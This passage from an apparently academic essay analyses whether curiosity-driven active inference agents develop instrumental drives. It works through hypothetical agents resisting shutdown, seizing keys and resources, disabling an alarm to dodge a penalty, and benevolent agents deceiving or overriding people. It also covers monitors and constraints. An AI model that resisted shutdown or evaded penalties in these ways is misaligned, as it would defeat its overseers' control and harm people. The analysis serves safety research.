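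An active inference agent that likes all four results equally looks every time because it values the answer at 1 bit, even though the answer cannot help it get anything else it wants.

The same difference appears in Gallow's example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow points out that stopping to improve itself or hoard resources would only delay the milk. Suppose the agent also has an epistemic term, and each minute of delay reduces pragmatic value by 0.1 bits. It passes a closed cupboard and could learn 3 bits by taking ten minutes to find out what is inside. It stops to look, because the delay reduces pragmatic value by only 1 bit.

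Such an agent would want better sensors for the same reason. If its forecast of its position and its sensor noise both have a variance of 1, a reading gives 0.5 bits of information about its position. A sensor with a quarter of the noise variance gives 1.16 bits. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 0.66 bits of pragmatic value to use the better sensor each time it was that uncertain, even if none of its preferences depended on its exact position.

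The case for computing power is weaker. Real agents can often learn more from the same data by thinking longer, and Tarsney counts this as a way of acquiring information. But the usual formula for expected information gain assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly, so a faster processor would not increase the expected gain. An agent that minimizes expected free energy has a reason to want more computing power only if its model includes its own reasoning mistakes, or the data it could not otherwise process.

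### A key and an off switch

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or pick up a key. Picking up the key lowers pragmatic value by 2 bits, but the key opens a room where the agent expects to learn 5 bits. The table shows each plan's expected free energy minus that of staying put, so negative numbers are better.

| Plan | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, then stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
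| Take the key, then stay | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Take the key, then enter the room | +2 | −5 | −3 |

An agent takes the key if it plans two steps ahead, but not if it plans only one. If the agent first had to earn the money for the key, with a penalty of 1 bit, the whole plan would still score −2, but only an agent that planned three steps ahead would start it. Each further link between a resource and the information it leads to requires another step of planning.

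An agent that is switched off loses whatever it would otherwise have learned. If it expects to gain 0.5 bits per step for the next 20 steps, being switched off now would lose it 10 bits, so it would give up as much as 10 bits of pragmatic value to prevent this. But if everything it is still uncertain about amounts to 4 bits, and none of it changes, it can lose at most 4 bits, however many steps remain. An agent that plans open-loop might still count 10 bits because it counts the same fact several times, and it might overvalue the key for the same reason. In a world that keeps producing new information, or beside a random television that the agent treats as a changing hidden state, the loss has no such limit, and 0.5 bits per step over 1,000 steps would come to 500 bits.

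This calculation depends on how the designer scores the steps after a shutdown. Without novelty, expected free energy equals risk plus ambiguity, and neither can be negative when observations are discrete. If the sum ends at shutdown, each step before it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Lower scores are better, so the agent does best by stopping at once. The rat's best look in the maze scored 1.61 nats, but switching itself off would score 0.

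To get the 10 bits, the designer has to assign a separate score to being switched off. One way is to treat being off as a blank observation that the agent likes as much as whatever it would otherwise see. The pragmatic values then cancel, leaving only the lost information. So the formula alone does not imply that the agent will prefer to keep running. That preference depends on a modelling choice that the designer might make without thinking about shutdown.

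### What the argument needs

Either example describes a real agent only if the agent looks far enough ahead, its model represents the means, and there is enough left to learn to outweigh its other preferences.

Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation for an agent that compares plans one by one. With four actions per step, there are about a trillion plans of 20 steps, which is one reason most active inference experiments use short plans in small mazes. But an agent can also learn from experience how much information usually follows an action, and act on that estimate without searching through plans. Training can therefore give it a long horizon even if it never works out why the key is useful.

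The model also has to connect the means with the information. An agent without a hidden state for "holding the key" cannot plan to hold it, and one whose model has no "off" state cannot plan to avoid being switched off. Training can partly substitute for planning here too, because an agent can form a habit of avoiding whatever usually came before a loss of reward.

The more an agent has left to learn, the stronger the competing preferences must be to make it comply. Suppose an agent sees one warning if it resists a shutdown, and prefers no warning to a warning by 1,000 to 1. The penalty for resisting is then $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$ bits, slightly less than the 10 bits left to learn in the first example, so the agent resists. When only 4 bits remain, any preference stronger than 16 to 1 makes it comply. A preference that is far too weak to make an agent comply when it starts exploring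 can therefore be more than strong enough once it has nearly finished.

On one view in AI safety, these conditions are unnecessary because minimising expected free energy is itself instrumental convergence. The theory does not fix how far ahead an agent should plan, and on this view the natural period is the agent's whole life, which for an AI might have no end. The total expected free energy would then be infinite, but the agent could supposedly still reduce it by learning to plan further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably.

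This argument is missing several steps. An agent cannot rank plans whose totals are all infinite unless it discounts later steps or takes an average. The score also does not reward the agent for planning further ahead. The designer sets the length of the plans, and if an agent compares five-step plans, no term in its score improves when it considers ten steps instead.

The argument also never shows that any particular resource lowers expected free energy. An agent with a strong preference for darkness minimises expected free energy by sitting in a dark room, and it needs no money or keys for that. If anything that minimises expected free energy counts as instrumental convergence, then sitting in the dark counts too, and calling a drive instrumentally convergent is no longer a reason to expect an agent to seek resources. Supporters of the view add that an advanced AI might come to believe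 that it is a free-energy-minimising agent, and put that belief ahead of the preferences its designers gave it. To do that, the AI would need a preference about what kind of agent it is, which the formula does not supply.

### Doubts about power-seeking

An agent might not pursue a resource even if it would be useful. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more. Expected free energy already accounts for such tradeoffs, so an agent that would learn only 1 bit in the locked room should leave the key alone. To predict that an agent will take the key, we need to know not just that information is useful, but how much the agent would learn and how much it would give up to get the key.

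Gallow also asks what an agent with random desires would do, and gets weaker results than Tarsney. They disagree partly about what counts as an outcome. In Tarsney's account, looking and not looking can lead to the same outcomes, so looking never leaves the agent worse off. Gallow argues that real agents can also care about what they did along the way. The example with two answers and two acts then has eight outcomes instead of four, because each outcome includes whether the agent looked. If the agent's desire for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve, it looks only about 58% of the time.

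Neither 58% nor 75% applies to an active inference agent, because its designer wrote one of its goals, gaining information, into its score. For the same reason, the common objection that power-seeking arguments should not assume random goals has little force here.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later, but has no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. The bias towards having more choices later can even favour risking death. In one game Gallow describes, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Random desires favour playing, because most of the possible plans begin that way.

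Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity has to show that they would go that far.

Thorstad's main target is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and co-workers. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises one result as showing that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. The reasoning depends on counting. Suppose an agent must end up permanently either off or in one of nine other situations, and every way of assigning ten different rewards to these ten outcomes is equally likely. Being off is then the best outcome only one time in ten.

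Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Designers could then make their agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states an option leads to is not a good guide to what an agent would do. Thorstad adds that training does not pick goals by shuffling rewards, just as a person who helps an old lady across the street is not merely lucky to have values that favour helping her over robbing her.

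Even in the Dreamland example, an information-seeker has a reason to avoid being switched off. It would not want to enter Dreamland, because it would learn nothing from counting sheep, however many states there were. But Thorstad's distinction about degree still applies, since an agent that wants to read one archive needs access only to that archive. The epistemic term would lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity only if this were the agent's best way to learn, after subtracting everything it could have learned from people and everything its preferences count against such a plan, and nobody has shown that it would be.

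Tarsney also sets limits on what the argument can predict. A ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals only if it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance between the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

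| Agent's utilities for the three outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 (easy to please) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 and 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the first option, and the other agent chooses the second. Which option gives more power depends on the agent's goals. Similarly, a telescope and a password both give an information-seeker access to something, but predicting which it will choose requires knowing what its model leaves uncertain.

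Tarsney argues that an agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses. Such power would be attractive to almost any agent that maximises expected utility. The general argument is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The theorems also assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes. Expected free energy rewards changes in belief along the way, so the theorems do not directly cover an active inference agent.

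### Empowerment is a different drive

Researchers who build agents without external rewards often use a measure called empowerment, which is easy to confuse with information-seeking. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines it as the most information that an agent's actions could carry about its future observations:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O) = \max_{p(a)}\big[H(O) - H(O|A)\big].$$

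Empowerment is high when the agent can bring about many different observations and reliably choose which one it gets. If each action always leads to the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can choose from. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) points out that empowerment captures control over the environment more directly than expected free energy, which emphasises information.

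The two can differ completely, as in the devices below. The figures are in bits and describe the next press or look, based on the agent's beliefs.

| Device | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight buttons, each lighting a different lamp, with known wiring | 0 | 3 |
| A screen about to show one of eight equally likely numbers, whatever the agent does | 3 | 0 |
| Eight buttons, each lighting a different lamp, with unknown wiring | 3 | 0 |

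A curious agent can learn up to 15.3 bits about the unknown wiring by pressing the buttons. It then knows which button lights which lamp, so the third device is now equivalent to the first. The agent has gained control of the lamps through curiosity, but has no further interest in using it. An empowerment-seeker would stay at the panel because it can still light any lamp it chooses.

Likewise, a curious agent has no use for the key once it has learned everything in the room, but an empowerment-seeking agent keeps it because it values being able to enter. Being switched off also permanently reduces empowerment to zero, and this loss does not shrink as the agent learns. Empowerment therefore gives an agent a more direct and lasting reason to hold on to resources and keep running than curiosity does.

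Some papers treat the two drives as closely related. Kiefer cites a claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which every policy is equally risky. Kiefer also argues that, without preferences, an active inference agent maximises the information that observations carry about hidden states, and that it chooses those states through its actions. But the buttons with known wiring are a case where the two drives cannot simply be equated. The agent already knows what each press will do, so no policy offers any information, yet it has complete control. The two drives agree more closely when one compares the whole range of available policies than when one scores a single policy, and expected free energy scores each policy singly.

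Kiefer also discusses the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varied actions and varied states over its whole future. If an agent chooses evenly among four actions, the reward for varied actions is 2 bits per step for as long as it survives. Such an agent avoids death because a dead agent has no more choices. It resembles an empowerment-seeker more than a curious agent, because it still has a reason to survive after it has learned everything.

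*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) combines curiosity and empowerment in one formula for agency and uses it to classify the usual instrumental goals. Resource acquisition falls under empowerment alone, and self-preservation under both. Kapelko calls this empirical support for the theory but reports no experiment, and concedes that the definition of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds". The classification also gives little support to the worry about expected free energy, because it derives resource-seeking from empowerment, which is not a term in expected free energy.

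### What curious agents have done

The best-known evidence that curiosity can lead to survival comes from video games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the study that put a television in a maze, rewarded agents only for prediction errors. Because an agent can sometimes get a high score just by learning to make the game last, the study also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying was just another event for the agents.

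The agents still learned to avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it brought them little reward. In Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. The agents stayed alive and scored points as a by-product. Curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the image, though they could do worse in a few, such as Atlantis. An earlier paper, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), reports that an agent trained only on curiosity got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

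These agents show that a drive to survive can arise in training without a preference for survival or an explicit plan to survive. But they avoided death only because what followed it was predictable and so earned little reward. If dying had taken them somewhere new each time, the same reward would have encouraged them to die. They were also rewarded for prediction error rather than information gain, so their behaviour does not show how long an active inference agent would keep trying to survive.

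The behavior seen in active inference experiments is less worrying. Friston and colleagues' simulated rat accepted a mildly unpleasant cue to get information, but the cue told it where to find its reward. There appears to be no published case of an active inference system acquiring resources or resisting interruption to get information. This is only weakly reassuring, because experimenters have mostly used small environments and short plans, and have rarely given their agents anything to acquire or any way to represent being switched off.

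This could be tested with a simple agent in a small grid containing a key, an archive and a switch that stops the agent, provided that the agent's model included the state of being switched off. Running the agent with and without the epistemic term would show whether that term made it take the key or block the switch. The experimenters could then let it finish reading the archive and try the switch again. An agent that had resisted only to get information should now let them turn it off, while one that was seeking control should still resist.

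## Limits on what information the agent seeks and how

An agent takes the key to the archive because its score counts whatever it might learn there but not how it got in. A designer can make the score count less of what the agent learns, or measure it differently, and can penalise or forbid some ways of getting information.

### Naming what is worth learning

In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, the designer names a quantity $s$, and the agent seeks information only about $s$. The paper argues that every model leaves things out and that an agent should resolve only the distinctions that could change what it ought to do.

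Suppose an agent's model has two unrelated hidden states, the room that contains the food, $s$, and the picture on a television, $z$. By the chain rule, an observation's information about both is

$$I(s,z;o) = I(s;o) + I(z;o\,|\,s).$$

The usual epistemic term counts both parts. With eight equally likely pictures, watching gives 0 + 3 bits at every step, which is how Model B traps the agent. If only $s$ counts, watching the television has no epistemic value, whether the model treats the pictures as noise or as hidden states.

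Naming $s$ also weakens the instrumental drives. If the food is in one of eight rooms and never moves, the agent can learn at most 3 bits about where it is. An agent that counts its information correctly would then give up at most 3 bits of pragmatic value for the information it could gain by getting a key or avoiding being switched off.

But the agent then assigns no epistemic value to information that is only about things the designer did not list. Suppose the corridor has a smoke detector and there is a 10% chance of a fire. Reading the detector would give 0.47 bits about the fire and nothing about the food, so it has no epistemic value. The agent would still check the detector if its preferences covered fires and it could plan to react to the reading. If it plans open-loop, or if the designer left fires out of its preferences, it has no reason to check.

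The agent can also miss facts that are useful only in combination. Suppose a slip of paper gives the food's location as "left" or "right", but a coin toss decided whether the slip is true or false, and a second slip records the toss. Each slip alone gives no information about the food, while the two together give 1 bit. An agent that values all information reads both slips, but one that values only information about the food and looks one step ahead reads neither.

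The paper's experiments do not test this restriction. In one set, simulated agents took eight measurements of a chemical plume to help decide where to send a response team or which sources to repair. Agents that valued both information and its usefulness for the decision reduced the expected loss by up to 39% compared with agents that valued usefulness alone. But the sources of the plume were the only unknowns, so there was no irrelevant information to exclude. In a search for new drugs, $s$ was the value of an unknown function at the point the agent queried. The paper proves that a measurement gives exactly as much information about this one value as about the whole function, so the narrower target excluded nothing.

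### Rewarding certainty

The active sensing objective that Wei describes gives the rat no reason to pull the lever that hides its food again and reveals the new place. It scores only the uncertainty left after an observation:

$$R^{AS}(b,a) = -E\big[H[b'(s')]\big],$$

where $b'$ is the agent's belief after the next observation. Up to a constant, Wei shows, this is the information gain measured from a uniform belief instead of from the agent's own. The agent cannot raise its score by making its own belief worse first, because that belief is no longer the starting point. In the same way, a cleaner paid by the bag of rubbish could profit by emptying the bins onto the floor, but a cleaner paid for a tidy room could not.

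The two measures differ by the entropy of the state that the agent predicts before it looks:

$$\text{information gain} = H[q(s'|a)] + R^{AS}(b,a).$$

If an action does not affect this entropy, both measures reward it equally. Active sensing therefore removes the reward for uncertainty that the agent creates, but keeps the reward for resolving uncertainty that exists anyway. The table gives examples in bits. The televisions show a new picture from a set of eight at each step, and the animal moves at random among eight places.

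| Choice | Extra information gain per step | Extra certainty per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever instead of leaving it alone | 1 | 0 |
| Switch on a television instead of leaving it off | 3 | 0 |
| Watch a television that is always on instead of looking elsewhere | 3 | 3 |
| Look elsewhere with the animal in a cage instead of loose | 0 | 3 |

A television that runs whether or not anyone watches is still a trap, because an agent that looks away becomes uncertain about the current picture. The last row shows a new problem. An agent rewarded for certainty has a reason to cage the animal, whereas an agent rewarded for information gain would lose a source of information by doing so. If the model tracked people instead of an animal, locking their doors would have the same effect. Rewarding certainty therefore removes one bad incentive but adds a drive to make the world predictable, which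 is close to the original dark-room problem.

A designer could instead reward any fall in the agent's uncertainty at each step and penalize any rise. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. The television that is always on could then give the agent at most 3 bits in total, instead of 3 bits per step. Caging the animal would also earn 3 bits only once. The incentive to control things would be much weaker, but it would not disappear unless the designer also excluded the animal from the quantities whose uncertainty affects the reward.

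### Penalties and prohibitions

Neither change affects where the agent looks for information. Someone's private letters might be the best evidence about the quantity the designer named. The designer can give a low preference to outcomes that involve intrusion, harm or unauthorised access, but expected free energy weighs that preference against information, so enough expected information could outweigh it.

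If an agent prefers no break-in to a break-in by a million to one, the penalty for breaking in is about 20 bits. English text carries very roughly 1 bit per letter, so a short sentence that the agent could not predict would outweigh that penalty. To offset a page of 2,000 letters, the preference would have to be about $10^{602}$ to one. A designer can set a penalty of 2,000 bits directly, but has to know in advance how much information the agent might ever find.

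Penalties therefore work better when the designer has also specified which information counts. If the agent can learn at most 3 bits about the food's location, information alone cannot outweigh a penalty of 20 bits. The agent might still break in to get the food itself if its preference for the food is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

The penalty also has to apply to the event itself rather than to a signal of it. If it applies to the sound of an alarm, and a break-in has a 5% chance of setting the alarm off, the expected penalty is only 1 bit, and disabling the alarm first would reduce it to zero. Applying the penalty to the hidden state "a break-in has happened" removes this loophole, provided the agent's model represents that state correctly.

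If an agent learns by tallying, with positive starting tallies, setting its preference for a break-in to exactly zero leaves it unable to rank its plans. The zero preference makes the penalty for a break-in infinite, and the agent never gives any outcome a probability of exactly zero. Every plan therefore has some chance of a break-in and an infinitely bad score.

A strict constraint avoids this by keeping the forbidden outcome out of the score. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes the standard form, in which an agent maximises its return subject to a limit on some expected cost. For an active inference agent, this would be

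$$\min_\pi G(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{break-in}\,|\,\pi) \le d.$$

Suppose an agent has the three plans below, which differ only in the information they provide and the chance of a break-in. Searching the records carries a small risk of opening a private file by mistake, which counts as a break-in.

| Plan | Information gain (bits) | Chance of a break-in | Gain minus a 20-bit penalty | Within a 1% limit? |
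|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Search public records | 8 | 0.5% | 7.9 | Yes |
| Break into the archive | 30 | 100% | 10 | No |

The agent with the penalty breaks into the archive, while the agent with the limit searches the public records and would do so even if the archive offered 30,000 bits. Many algorithms enforce such a limit through a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty that rises until the agent stays within the limit. In this example, the penalty must exceed about 22 bits to prevent the break-in, or about 52 bits if the archive offers 60.

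A limit on probability still allows some break-ins. An agent that can randomise could break in about once in every 200 decisions, search the public records the rest of the time, and stay within the 1% limit. An agent that wrongly believes it has permission would also forecast no break-in and so see no conflict with the limit. The survey recommends backing up constraints in training with monitors and shields that act while the system runs. A shield that blocked every break-in would amount to a ban, but a shield can block only the break-ins it detects.

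Penalties can also conflict with guarantees about learning. Li and colleagues describe the penalty on outcomes as a "soft constraint", and their guarantee requires a curiosity coefficient high enough that the penalty does not outweigh the value of the information. Suppose the only informative query carries an expected penalty of 20 and offers 0.5 nats. The coefficient must then be at least 40, and a designer who raises it that far to secure the guarantee would stop the penalty from deterring the agent. The conflict disappears if a query with no penalty offers some information, because any level of curiosity then meets the condition.

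### The case for active inference as a safe design

Some researchers argue that active inference is a good basis for safe AI. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues call it "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Users can explicitly write an agent's goals and commitments into its world model, and any difference in behaviour comes from a difference in that model. *Active inference*, a 2026 paper on assessing agency in AI systems, adds that these agents expose their uncertainty and how they evaluate alternatives, unlike deep networks trained end to end.

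This would help with both failure modes. Someone who inspected the scores in the table above before the agent acted would see that 30 bits of information had outweighed a 20-bit penalty. Such a trade-off is much harder to find in a large neural network.

Da Costa and colleagues also argue that minimising expected free energy leads to risk-averse decisions, but this holds only for outcomes to which the designer's preferences assign very low probability. Suppose the preferences are 0.6 for a good outcome, 0.3 for a mediocre one and 0.1 for a bad one, and there is no ambiguity. A guaranteed mediocre outcome has a risk of 1.74 bits. An even gamble between good and bad has a risk of 1.03 bits, so the agent gambles. If the designer lowers the preference for the bad outcome to 0.001 and adds the difference to the good one, the gamble's risk rises to 4.24 bits and the agent takes the mediocre outcome.

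Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, tested a related idea in simulated traffic. They gave cars gatekeepers, which are programs that simulated 128 possible futures and switched a car from aggressive to defensive driving when the expected loss crossed a threshold. In the first half of each run, when all 12 cars under study had gatekeepers, they crashed about as rarely as cars that always drove defensively. In the second half, they crashed more often than those cars.

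For safety-critical uses, Walters and colleagues suggest the free energy of the future, which counts information gain against a plan. This would remove the attraction of both the television and the archive, but it would also discourage useful checks. If there is a 10% chance that a car is in the blind spot, looking would add a 0.47-bit penalty. Walters and colleagues' experiment does not show how serious this problem is, because they left out the information term and let the gatekeepers observe everything in the simulation.

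### Agents that care about other people

A more ambitious proposal is to make other people's wellbeing part of what the agent prefers. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) define a person's wellbeing as the log probability of their experiences under their own model of the world, and harm as the negative of this, which is surprise. An agent would learn the person's model, prefer low harm, and ask questions when unsure what the person wanted. They illustrate this with a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm.

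Equating harm with surprise is safe only if the person's model describes what the person wants. If a prisoner is 99% sure of being beaten each day, a beating would count as only about 0.01 bits of harm, while a rescue the prisoner gave a one-in-a-thousand chance would count as about 10 bits. The proposal avoids this by treating the model as a description of how things should be from the person's point of view. The agent then has to separate the person's wishes from the person's forecasts, even though both affect what the person does.

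Another problem with the formula for the First Law is that it makes the agent match a preferred distribution of harm, such as one that falls off exponentially. Suppose that distribution gives a probability of 1/2 to no harm, 1/4 to one unit, 1/8 to two units, and so on. A plan that is certain to cause no harm has a risk of 1 bit, while a plan that causes harm with exactly these frequencies has a risk of 0. If the two plans have equal ambiguity, the agent chooses the harmful one. Scoring harm by pragmatic value alone would reverse the choice, because the harmless plan scores −1 and the harmful plan −2.

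Da Costa and colleagues warn that even under the laws, a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good or override their orders. They would limit what such agents can do until the agents understand people's interests better than people do. They also expect an agent to learn to protect its own existence, because it has to exist to prevent harm. The instrumental drive to survive thus returns, though the design is supposed to make it give way to people's wellbeing. No agent can yet learn the structure of other people's models.

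In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent predicted its partner's moves and gave a weight $w$ to the partner's points and $1-w$ to its own. Agents with $w = 0$ mostly defected, even when they learned about their partners as they played. Cooperation lasted when both agents gave enough weight to each other's points, so it depended on a concern for the other player that the designers had put in by hand.

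That concern also made agents easy to exploit. In a single round against a player who is certain to defect, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the defector gains 4, so the agent cooperates whenever $w$ is above 0.2. Against a player who is certain to cooperate, it cooperates only when $w$ is above 0.4. An agent that cares moderately about others can therefore keep giving points to a player who never cooperates.

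The experiment also complicates the argument that explicit preferences make an agent transparent. Albarracin and colleagues gave their agents the usual preference vectors, but a separate module chose the moves based directly on the game's points. The vectors had no effect on the moves, so inspecting them was not a reliable way to learn the agents' goals.

### Who specifies the preferences

Critics reply that having an explicit place for preferences does not help anyone choose them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that designers usually have to specify preferences in advance, and that research has largely neglected how to do this. In their tests on a 3×3 grid, agents with a strict goal for every step all reached the final square in every episode from the eighth onwards, but learned less about how the grid worked. Agents with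 only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six shortest routes. Specifying every step therefore restrains exploration, but it could leave an agent poorly prepared if someone blocked its usual route.

Walters and colleagues write that stakeholders "need only specify their preferences", but the traffic test required much more. The researchers had to choose how to score speed, collisions and the distance between cars, and they used rules of thumb to set several of the scoring constants and the threshold for intervening.

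According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), writing constraints that capture every safety requirement still takes too much work to be practical. A system can instead infer constraints from people's judgments about which of two behaviours is worse, but these judgments don't show how much worse. Suppose three outcomes have costs of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 2 and 30. People would rank them the same way in both cases. A plan with a 90% chance of the mildest outcome and a 10% chance of the worst has an expected cost of 1.2 in the first case and 3.9 in the second, so a limit of 2 on expected cost would allow the plan only in the first case.

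Curiosity might help here if the designer specifies people's preferences as what the agent should learn. *Pragmatic Curiosity* tested this on three engineering problems, in which agents saw answers to questions about which of two designs was better. In one problem, agents allocated electricity while balancing cost, fairness, priority users and resilience. Agents that chose only what currently looked best reached an average preference score of −1.95, while those that also valued information about the preferences reached 5.92.

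A fixed formula generated the answers in these experiments, whereas people can change their minds or be persuaded. An agent that can influence the people it questions could benefit from unsettling their opinions and asking again, as the rat benefits from its lever. The designers also chose which features of each design the comparisons could include, so the agents could not learn about any concern those features left out.
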